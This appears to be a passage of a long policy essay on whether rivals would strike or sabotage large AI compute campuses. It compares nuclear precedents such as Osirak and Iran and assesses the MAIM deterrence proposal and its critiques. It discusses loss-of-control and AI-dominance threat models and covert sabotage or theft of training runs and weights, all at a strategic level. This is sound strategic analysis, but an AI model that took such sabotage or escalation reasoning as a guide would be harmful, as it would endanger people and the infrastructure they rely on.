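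Secrecy can either discourage an attack or encourage one. An attacker that knows it has found only seven of the ten sites can't expect to destroy eight, so it shouldn't strike. But an attacker that wrongly believes it has found them all may strike anyway, and the discovery of hidden sites is itself alarming. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five essays, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period in which rivals don't know how much progress the others have made. On her view, a visible campus might be safer than a network of unknown size. This is probably true only if outsiders can also learn what the campus is for, which satellite images don't show.

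Dispersing or hardening a project can also invite an attack before the work is finished. Suppose a rival is 40 percent sure that a campus is threatening, and learns that its owner will move the chips to ten sites within a year. An attack now is worth 28 − 15 = 13. In a year it would be worth almost nothing, because its chance of success would fall to 38 percent. The owner would do better to build several sites from the start than to announce a plan to disperse or harden a single site later.

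The rule leaves out the attacker's alternatives, such as covert sabotage like Stuxnet, which costs less. It also assumes that an attack either works or fails, but most attacks on weapons programs have delayed them, and some may have made the victim try harder.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back. The UN Security Council condemned the raid with American support, and the United States delayed deliveries of fighter jets to Israel for a few months. Israel therefore faced only minor immediate consequences, and the reactor never operated.

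Historians dispute how the raid affected Iraq's weapons program. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had no organized weapons program before the raid, and that the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which took longer but was easier to hide. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, said that the program's staff grew from 400 to 7,000. He is unreliable, since his warnings about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion proved wrong, but historians agree that the program expanded greatly in the 1980s.

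Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and that it might have had one if the reactor had been making plutonium. The raid probably did delay the earliest possible bomb. But it destroyed a reactor that inspectors had been monitoring, and the work that replaced it went on without any outside monitoring. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear program in 1991, American planners knew of only a few of its sites, and UN inspectors later found many more.

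Israel's second raid went better. On September 6, 2007, its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that American intelligence identified as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate, and no evidence has emerged that it built another reactor. Israel kept silent about the raid until 2018, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to pretend that he had lost nothing that called for retaliation.

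Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building, but he declined because his intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons program. Israel saw much the same evidence and attacked. A Syrian bomb would have endangered Israel far more than the United States, so Israel could justify an attack on weaker evidence than the United States could.

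### China in 1963 and 1964

The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China could test a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action or at least Soviet consent. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation.

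China tested its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964. There was no preventive strike, and its nuclear program advanced quickly to a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The aggression that some American officials had feared didn't follow, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the first test.

American analysts had also expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A strike based on that belief might have spared the enrichment plant and left the United States facing a hostile China that could still build a bomb.

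### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and commanders on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired at an American air base in Qatar, after giving enough warning that nobody died. A ceasefire followed the next day.

The damage to the buildings was severe, but the effect on the program is uncertain. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a delay of a few months in a leaked early assessment, while a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

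The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, with the nuclear program among their stated reasons, which suggests the first attack had not settled the matter. The second attack's effect on the program is hard to separate from the effects of a much wider war. Iran's retaliation was also much wider and included the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, so those strikes were a side effect of a war fought partly to stop a nuclear program rather than AI development.

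### What the nuclear cases suggest

The strikes clearly worked better against concentrated programs. Osirak and al-Kibar were single buildings that their owners couldn't replace, and one raid destroyed each of them in minutes. Iran had spread its program over several sites and put the most sensitive one inside a mountain, and after two wars outsiders still disagree about what the strikes achieved. Iraq became much harder to disarm once it had scattered its program.

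The cases are weaker evidence that concentration made an attack more likely. Israel and the United States attacked Iran even though its program was dispersed and buried. All four cases were also chosen because a state attacked or seriously considered it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied every such case between 1941 and 2000, and found in 2010 that states were more likely to target a country's nuclear program if the two had fought before, the country was highly autocratic, or their foreign policies diverged. On that evidence, hostility between two governments matters a great deal, whatever the layout of the sites.

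The United States also had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to keep its monopoly. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among those whose logic pointed to a preventive war on the Soviet Union. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might similarly go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals. If the leading state attacked to keep a monopoly, its target would be the state that is behind, which would be easier to hold back if its compute were concentrated.

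### What differs for AI

Israel knew roughly when Osirak would receive its fuel, and it attacked before then because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material. AI offers no such date. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects very capable AI to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no obvious moment for an attack. Powell's and Fearon's theory also implies that gradual shifts in power are easier to settle by bargaining. However, a single campus could undo some of this reassurance, because its opening date gives a worried rival a deadline to act.

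*Civilian use.* Enriching uranium to 90 percent has almost no civilian purpose, but the chips that train a chatbot could also train a model for weapons design. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI a "dead zone" for arms control, because governments can barely tell its civilian and military uses apart, and inspections thorough enough to do so would expose commercial and military secrets. This keeps the first term of the rule uncertain for an attacker. Civilian use also gives the attacker a reason to hold back, since a strike on a commercial campus would hurt banks, hospitals and foreign customers.

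Bombing a reactor ends its supply of plutonium, but a trained model survives an attack on its campus if the weights are stored elsewhere. An attacker that wants to prevent a model from existing therefore has to act during the campus's construction or the training run, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. If it waits for proof of the model's capabilities, it can still reduce the number of copies the owner can run, but it can't eliminate the model.

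*Nuclear weapons.* Israel and the United States struck countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so an attack by one on the other would risk nuclear war. Adding a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would do 10,000 units of harm raises the attacker's cost from 15 to 115. At that cost, an attack would not be worthwhile even if the project were certainly threatening and the attack certain to work. It would be worthwhile for a leader who thinks that losing the AI race would be about as bad as nuclear war. If the harm from losing is also set at 10,000, attacking the single campus in the table has an expected benefit of 2,800.

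The 1 percent figure is invented, and the war in Ukraine is some evidence for a lower one in at least one setting. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, bombed data centers in nuclear-armed Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But the two countries were already at war, and Russia's survival does not depend on Yandex's supercomputers.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Whether a leader could reasonably fear an AI rival enough to attack preventively depends on how AI affects nuclear weapons, a question Goldstein and Salib also raise in a Lawfare article. James Fearon, who set out the commitment problem, takes up the question in Kreps and colleagues' collection and doubts that AI would produce a shift in power large enough to fight over. He argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade however good the attacker's drones are. North Korea's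 economy is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion.

To escape nuclear deterrence, a state with superior AI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time, and would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A state that feared a perfect missile defense could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side that cares more can bid up the risk even if it is weaker.

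Fearon concedes that AI could weaken a rival's nuclear forces until the rival adapted, and that the adaptation might bring its own dangers. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own initiative. A leader who mainly feared that a rival would lose control of its AI would not be much reassured that nuclear weapons still deter invasion.

Other skeptics doubt that AI would quickly turn into power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think tank report on US-China rivalry, argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it cheaply and usefully to gain wealth or influence, and might sometimes fail to. Mazarr similarly points out that validating discoveries and manufacturing goods takes years.

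### RAND's games and papers

RAND has done the most work on how officials might react to a rival's AI project. Girven describes a program of two-hour tabletop games in which policymakers, researchers and people from industry deal with an AI crisis. Over a year the team ran 52 games based on nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a game.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a game scenario that bears directly on centralized projects. The players act as advisers to an American president, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. In the first turn, the players learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that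 amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

The players' beliefs about the value of being first largely determined how aggressive a response they would support. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that could help American AI but might destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about the safety of the technology leaned toward an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of America's lead. Players kept asking how they could check the technical claims these positions depended on.

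The games are good evidence of what American advisers disagree about, but weaker evidence of what a real government would do. Six two-hour sessions are a small sample, and the players faced no real consequences. They were also told about the Chinese program as a reported fact, with a price and a deadline, which real intelligence rarely provides. The published summary doesn't describe a team playing China, so the games can't show how Beijing would judge a similar American project.

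In written work for RAND, Burdette and Demelash reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They built a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war, applied it to AGI, and judge the risk low in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds the risk highest when leaders believe in very powerful AI. The newsletter adds that experts who convince governments of AI's importance may therefore also make an attack more likely.

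RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish summary of another RAND paper, says that uncertainty about what AGI will do might strengthen the pressure to act early, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a vague and distant danger. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor fits the first possibility, and the American decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 fits the second.

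Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of mathematical games and works out what the players would most likely do in each. When he adds shared dangers, such as misuse or proliferation, he finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. This result depends on the payoffs he assigns, and participants in the tabletop games could not agree on the payoffs.

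### Do leaders believe that dominance is near?

If belief drives the risk, the current beliefs of American and Chinese leaders matter more than the true state of the technology. Mazarr thinks neither government expects a sudden loss. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI counts as much as having the best model. The August 2026 CNAS report similarly finds that AGI is a growing priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI policy the way it guides Silicon Valley.

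Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also writes in Kreps and colleagues' collection, adds that China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and try to apply it better. In that case an attack would destroy what China hoped to steal, and espionage would be a greater threat to an American megaproject than a missile strike.

These readings could go out of date quickly. Mazarr wrote his essay before the American president set up a "Super Intelligence Force", and officials who use such words in public may come to act on them. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change minds on both sides. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he notes that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it because bold claims attract investors.

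Mazarr's main practical objection to preventive strikes is that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A government that relies on this difficulty for protection has a reason not to move its frontier training to one campus.

### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies, each of which affects a different part of the decision rule. Protecting a project, by hiding, hardening or duplicating it, lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Threatening retaliation raises the losses an attacker can expect. Reassurance, through transparency or a share in the benefits, reduces the harm that a rival expects from the project.

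The strategies interfere with one another. A state can't make its AI projects as safe as possible from attack and also leave them exposed to show its good intentions. Sharing technology may calm a rival while making it stronger. The threat of retaliation deters only attackers who expect to be identified, so it works better against missiles than against covert sabotage. Mueller also warns that better defenses may not be enough if a rival loses little by trying an attack that will probably fail.

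Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favor making the American AI industry resilient, so that the country can withstand the transition to AGI however it goes. The advantage of resilience over the other options is that spare capacity threatens nobody. But it makes the industry less efficient, which private companies may refuse to accept without government pressure.

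### Has any government said it would strike?

No government appears to have announced a policy of attacking foreign AI projects to keep them from becoming too powerful. By contrast, after Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor, Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared that the country would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it, and later Israeli governments have acted on that doctrine.

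Iran's threats against Stargate UAE and other American AI data centers in the region come closest to threats of preventive attack. But Iran presents the data centers as targets in its war with the United States, and has not claimed that it must stop American AI from advancing. Ukraine's president likewise described the strikes on Russian data centers as a response in kind.

The idea has reached think tanks in Washington. The CNAS report recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI project. Such an exercise would not be a policy of intervention, and the report also urges diplomatic channels on AI with China. It says the prospects for these have improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May 2026. Mazarr has proposed that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, which neither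 appears to have done.

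## Would mutual threats of sabotage keep rivals from racing or attacking?

Threats of sabotage might slow a race between great powers and steer it away from the most dangerous methods, but governments probably can't rely on them to prevent one. The best-known plan for using such threats, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), also requires governments to leave their AI projects open to attack, because a country that protects its projects by hardening, hiding or dispersing them weakens the threat meant to restrain it.

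### The proposal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the plan in March 2025 with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They revised it that April. The plan concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a country that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, and that a country that lost control of one would endanger everybody. They expect a rival government to disable the project before it is finished, because it would fear for its survival in both cases.

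They find the threat believable because they think AI projects are fairly easy to disable. They describe a ladder of hostile acts, which a state would climb only as far as it needed to:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data center or its power and cooling.
4. Strikes on data centers, which they consider probably unnecessary.
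5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

On this view, a state that seeks an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion." Rivals would need only a shared understanding of their situation, not a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In their TIME article for general readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they say only that they expect MAIM to become the default.

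*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the threat of sabotage to argue against the proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. If a government moved its best researchers and chips to a compound in the desert, satellites would see it and rivals could attack it. The paper instead recommends that the United States compete hard in AI and keep advanced chips away from terrorists, without trying for a monopoly.

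*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments would have to work to maintain the balance. It recommends that they tell each other what would provoke each step of escalation, and improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. It also recommends building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. The threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections, which would make them less likely to attack a data center that only serves consumers. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, without exposing its secrets.

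### Why the scheme needs exposed projects

The last measure is an agreement not to fortify data centers, modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. Each had feared that a side with strong defenses might strike first and survive retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that even rumors of a fortified AI project could persuade a rival that its owner was seeking dominance.

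This reverses the usual advice to campus owners. One large desert site that is easy to photograph and has no air defenses suits deterrence very well, although Hendrycks and colleagues warn against building one to win a monopoly. Low-communication training would weaken the scheme by giving rivals more sites to find and disable. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's critique, someone who apparently worked on the proposal accepts this and suggests that states might agree to centralize their compute anyway to stay vulnerable to each other.

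An agreement of this kind would be harder to check than the 1972 treaty. Satellites could count interceptor silos and large radars, and could spot concrete roofs and air defenses at a campus. They could not see staff vetting, encryption or compartmentalized access, which protect against saboteurs as well as thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard model weights against terrorists, so their proposal needs security that stops weak attackers but still lets great powers in. On RAND's five-level scale, that would mean staying at about level 3. A government is unlikely to choose that level if it thinks a rival may steal the weights.

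The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defenses against smaller powers. AI projects raise a similar problem, because the Emirates are considering fortifications to protect against Iran rather than to win a race against a superpower. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its project while refusing demands for transparency will amply confirm to its rivals that its intentions are belligerent.

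Hardening is weaker evidence of hostile intent when more harmless projects do it too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a large project is a bid for dominance, and that 90 percent of such bids would be hardened. If only 10 percent of ordinary commercial projects were hardened, seeing air defenses and thick concrete would raise the rival's estimate to 50 percent. If drone attacks had persuaded 60 percent of commercial owners to harden their projects, the estimate would rise only to 14 percent. Hardening is therefore much weaker evidence after the strikes of 2026 than it would have been when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their reply.

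### How reliable would the sabotage have to be?

The most systematic critique is MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI agrees that states won't sit idly by while a rival builds superhuman AI. But it doubts that the plan meets the seven conditions it sets for successful deterrence:

- Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
- The deterring state can monitor the red line.
- It can communicate the red line clearly.
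- Its ability to carry out the threat is believable.
- Its willingness to do so is believable too.
- The threatened cost outweighs the possible gain.
- The other side responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI sees problems with all of these conditions except clear communication, which it hardly discusses separately. It still thinks the last condition might partly help the plan. Leaders who dislike gambling may hold back from a project that a rival will probably ruin, even if the average payoff favors racing.

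To deter a state from racing, the sabotage would have to be very reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state's campus is worth 30 to it for ordinary commercial work, and that finishing a superintelligence first would be worth another 100. If the state gives up the project, it keeps 30. If it continues, it ends with 130, unless a rival destroys the campus and leaves it with nothing. Continuing has the higher expected value unless the rival's chance of destroying the campus is above 77 percent, since 1 − 30/130 ≈ 0.77.

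To stop the project, the rival has to notice it in time, be willing to act, and succeed. If each of these has a 90 percent chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the combined chance is 73 percent and the state continues the project. At 95 percent each, the combined chance is 86 percent and the state gives up. A threat to the project alone deters less as the prize grows. If winning is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the combined chance has to be above 97 percent for the state to give up.

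Covert sabotage alone doesn't deter at all in this example, because a ruined training run leaves the state with its campus, worth 30, which is what it would have had if it had given up. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a similar objection in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, arguing that halting a project costs a state essentially as much as a rival's sabotage would. They are right about covert sabotage, but the objection is weaker for a strike, which would destroy the campus that a state could still use to sell computing if it halted its project.

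Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the plan can be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also divert money from research to protection. This is a reasonable defense of the more modest claim that threats would slow a race and make it somewhat safer. They also maintain, without offering evidence, that no state would in practice pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response.

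MIRI draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI's writer had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development, but notes that the sample is limited. Similarly, Stuxnet's sabotage of Natanz probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by months.

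If sabotage only delays the project, the rival has to threaten something beyond it. Strategists call threatening to make an action fail "deterrence by denial" and threatening to make the other side regret it "deterrence by punishment". MIRI argues that MAIM begins as denial but would probably need punishment to work, and that punishment is less stable and more likely to escalate. In the example, suppose the rival has a 73 percent chance of ruining the run but leaves the campus intact. To make continuing unprofitable, it would have to inflict a further loss of more than 37 whenever it acted, which is more than the campus is worth.

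### Can a rival tell when to act?

The plan's main red line is what its supporters call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help and builds the next generation. According to MIRI, Hendrycks gave this example in a post on X after the paper had left the line imprecise.

MIRI thinks that waiting until research is fully automated to respond would be too late. Fully automated research differs very little from automated software development, which nearly everyone accepts, and automation will increase smoothly, with no obvious moment to object. Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and better tools can improve a model after its training ends. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to salami slicing, because a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

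Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time. They add that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Though the exact threshold is unknown, nobody has taken down the American power grid.

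The argument about ambiguity is only partly right. An ambiguous threat can work when both sides would recognize the forbidden act. Washington is vague about how it would respond to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but the invasion itself would be obvious. Automated research happens inside a rival's buildings and is a matter of degree, so it would be unclear both whether the forbidden act had happened and what the response would be.

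Arnold, a political scientist, warns that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead. He also fears a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack and so decides to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM.

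The plan does not cause poor visibility, but a government that has prepared its sabotage and promised to use it can act on a false alarm more quickly, and may feel that it has to. An agreed escalation ladder might lead it to begin with a cyberattack instead of a missile, though. No real case shows which effect would be stronger.

Arnold also notes that at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites. A single merged project would give foreign intelligence services less to watch, so in this respect MAIM is an argument for merging. But watching a rival's research closely enough to judge its progress is hard to separate from stealing it. The commenter who defended the plan also accepts this, and says stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two sides. If that is right, rivals would fear a project with excellent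 security more than one that leaks.

Inspections would solve much of the problem if governments accepted them, but MIRI finds the plan circular on this point. The threat of sabotage would persuade a rival to admit inspectors, yet without inspectors nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks a state might have to threaten other assets to break the circle. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with each state's own spying and develop into verification, but they don't explain why a state would let the first inspectors in. The nuclear precedent suggests this could take a long time, since the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.

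### Would a government carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country threatened with sabotage could deter it by threatening to retaliate. They read the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of threat to show that ambiguous red lines work, but the example is at least as useful to their critics. If the threat has protected the American power grid, it might also protect the power supply of an American AI campus, and so deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

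Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the plan depends on neither retaliation nor knowing who carried out the sabotage. A state that expects to lose its project has less reason to build it, whoever the saboteur is. This answers the objection that nobody could attribute an attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line and that the saboteur is willing to go further. Anonymous sabotage can't do that reliably, because the victim might blame the wrong country or think that a chip had failed. Sabotage meant as a warning therefore has to be traceable, which exposes the saboteur to retaliation.

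Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects most strongly to the comparison with nuclear weapons. He argues that the Cold War never turned into open war because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither had much reason to try. MAIM would instead base stability on a constant threat to strike first. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could probably prevent the attack, so rivals would have to act early. In their commentary, Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

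Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the nuclear comparison only as a teaching aid. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by attacking first. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can arrange something more stable. This corrects a misunderstanding but makes the plan less reassuring, because the attacks on Iran in 2025 didn't prevent a wider war, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

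The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage a rival's AI development unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defense. They expect opinion to change as governments grasp the stakes, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but a government that sabotaged a data center today would be attacking what most of the world regards as a legitimate business.

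### Other ways to avoid a clash

MIRI would keep the threats but set the red line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or at the concentration of compute needed for frontier development. Outsiders can monitor both more easily than the progress of research. A gigawatt campus would cross this line however its owner used it. MIRI accepts that the rule would delay some of the benefits of AI. The rule would also require the United States and China to give up an industry in which American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

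Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite approach without quite recommending it. The United States would harden its projects, hide their progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. This would preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory, which a rival would fear. Wildeford and Delaney call the approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement about red lines.

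The mutual promise not to attack is only one part of a strategy that Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium. Each government would also improve its intelligence on foreign projects and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would prepare its society and AI industry to absorb an attack, by dispersing, hiding and hardening data centers and keeping spare capacity. An attacker would then gain little and could still expect retaliation.

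Mazarr's case depends on AI advancing in many small, uneven steps. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. A six-month lead amounts to six months of progress at today's pace, but if automation made the leader's research ten times as fast, it would gain five years of progress in that time. If Mazarr is right about the pace, a rival can wait and preventive sabotage makes little sense, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the first signs of a recursion might lead rivals to break their promises not to attack.

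The strategy also has an internal conflict. Mazarr wants each side to know as much as possible about the other's projects while concealing parts of its own. If both succeed at concealment, neither will have the knowledge that he expects to calm them.

Frelinger and Mueller call their own plan for a resilient AI industry "AGI Rideout". Like Mazarr, they borrow from what stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. They would also develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It therefore depends less than Mazarr's on guessing how fast AI will progress.

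RAND researchers have also made a commercial case for resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats the competition partly as a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Although Jackson's concern is not missile strikes, a company that had prepared for accidents could reuse some of the same backups after an attack.

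The strategies lead to very different advice about where to put the chips. The layouts in the table are mostly inferences, because only some of the proposals discuss the number of sites.

| Strategy | What would prevent a clash | Layout it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Each side can disable the other's bid for dominance | A few large, remote, unfortified sites, open to inspection |
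| MIRI's earlier red lines | Threats against anyone who gathers enough compute | No frontier-scale campus |
| Wildeford and Delaney's alternative | Strong defenses and massive retaliation | Hardened sites, with their progress hidden |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Promises of restraint, and attacks that gain little | Many sites, some of them concealed |
| Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout | An AI industry that can withstand a crisis, and counters to AI-enabled weapons | Spare capacity in several places |

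The worst outcome might come from two governments following different strategies. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice to disperse and hide its data centers while Beijing believed in MAIM, Beijing would see that it was losing its ability to sabotage the project and might strike before the move was complete. To avoid this, governments would have to explain their reasons to each other before they began to build.

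### What governments have said

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have endorsed MAIM or formally answered it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for data centers for military and intelligence work that could resist the most capable state attackers, which would make sabotage harder. The same month, China's government proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI, which might help with communication but does not involve deterrence by sabotage.

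If Mazarr is right, officials in neither capital yet feel the fear that is supposed to motivate threats of sabotage, but that may change. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts the probability that China will expect an American lead to disempower it at about 70 percent, because he thinks Chinese awareness of AI will grow greatly. If China then had a 60 percent chance of choosing sabotage, an invented figure, the chance of both would be 42 percent, too low to call sabotage the default.

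MIRI asks why, if the logic of sabotage is so strong, nobody has observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke them, or sabotage may have begun and its victims mistake it for ordinary faults. Public evidence can't rule out hidden sabotage, but it would not help the plan much, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and neither government has announced that it is ready.
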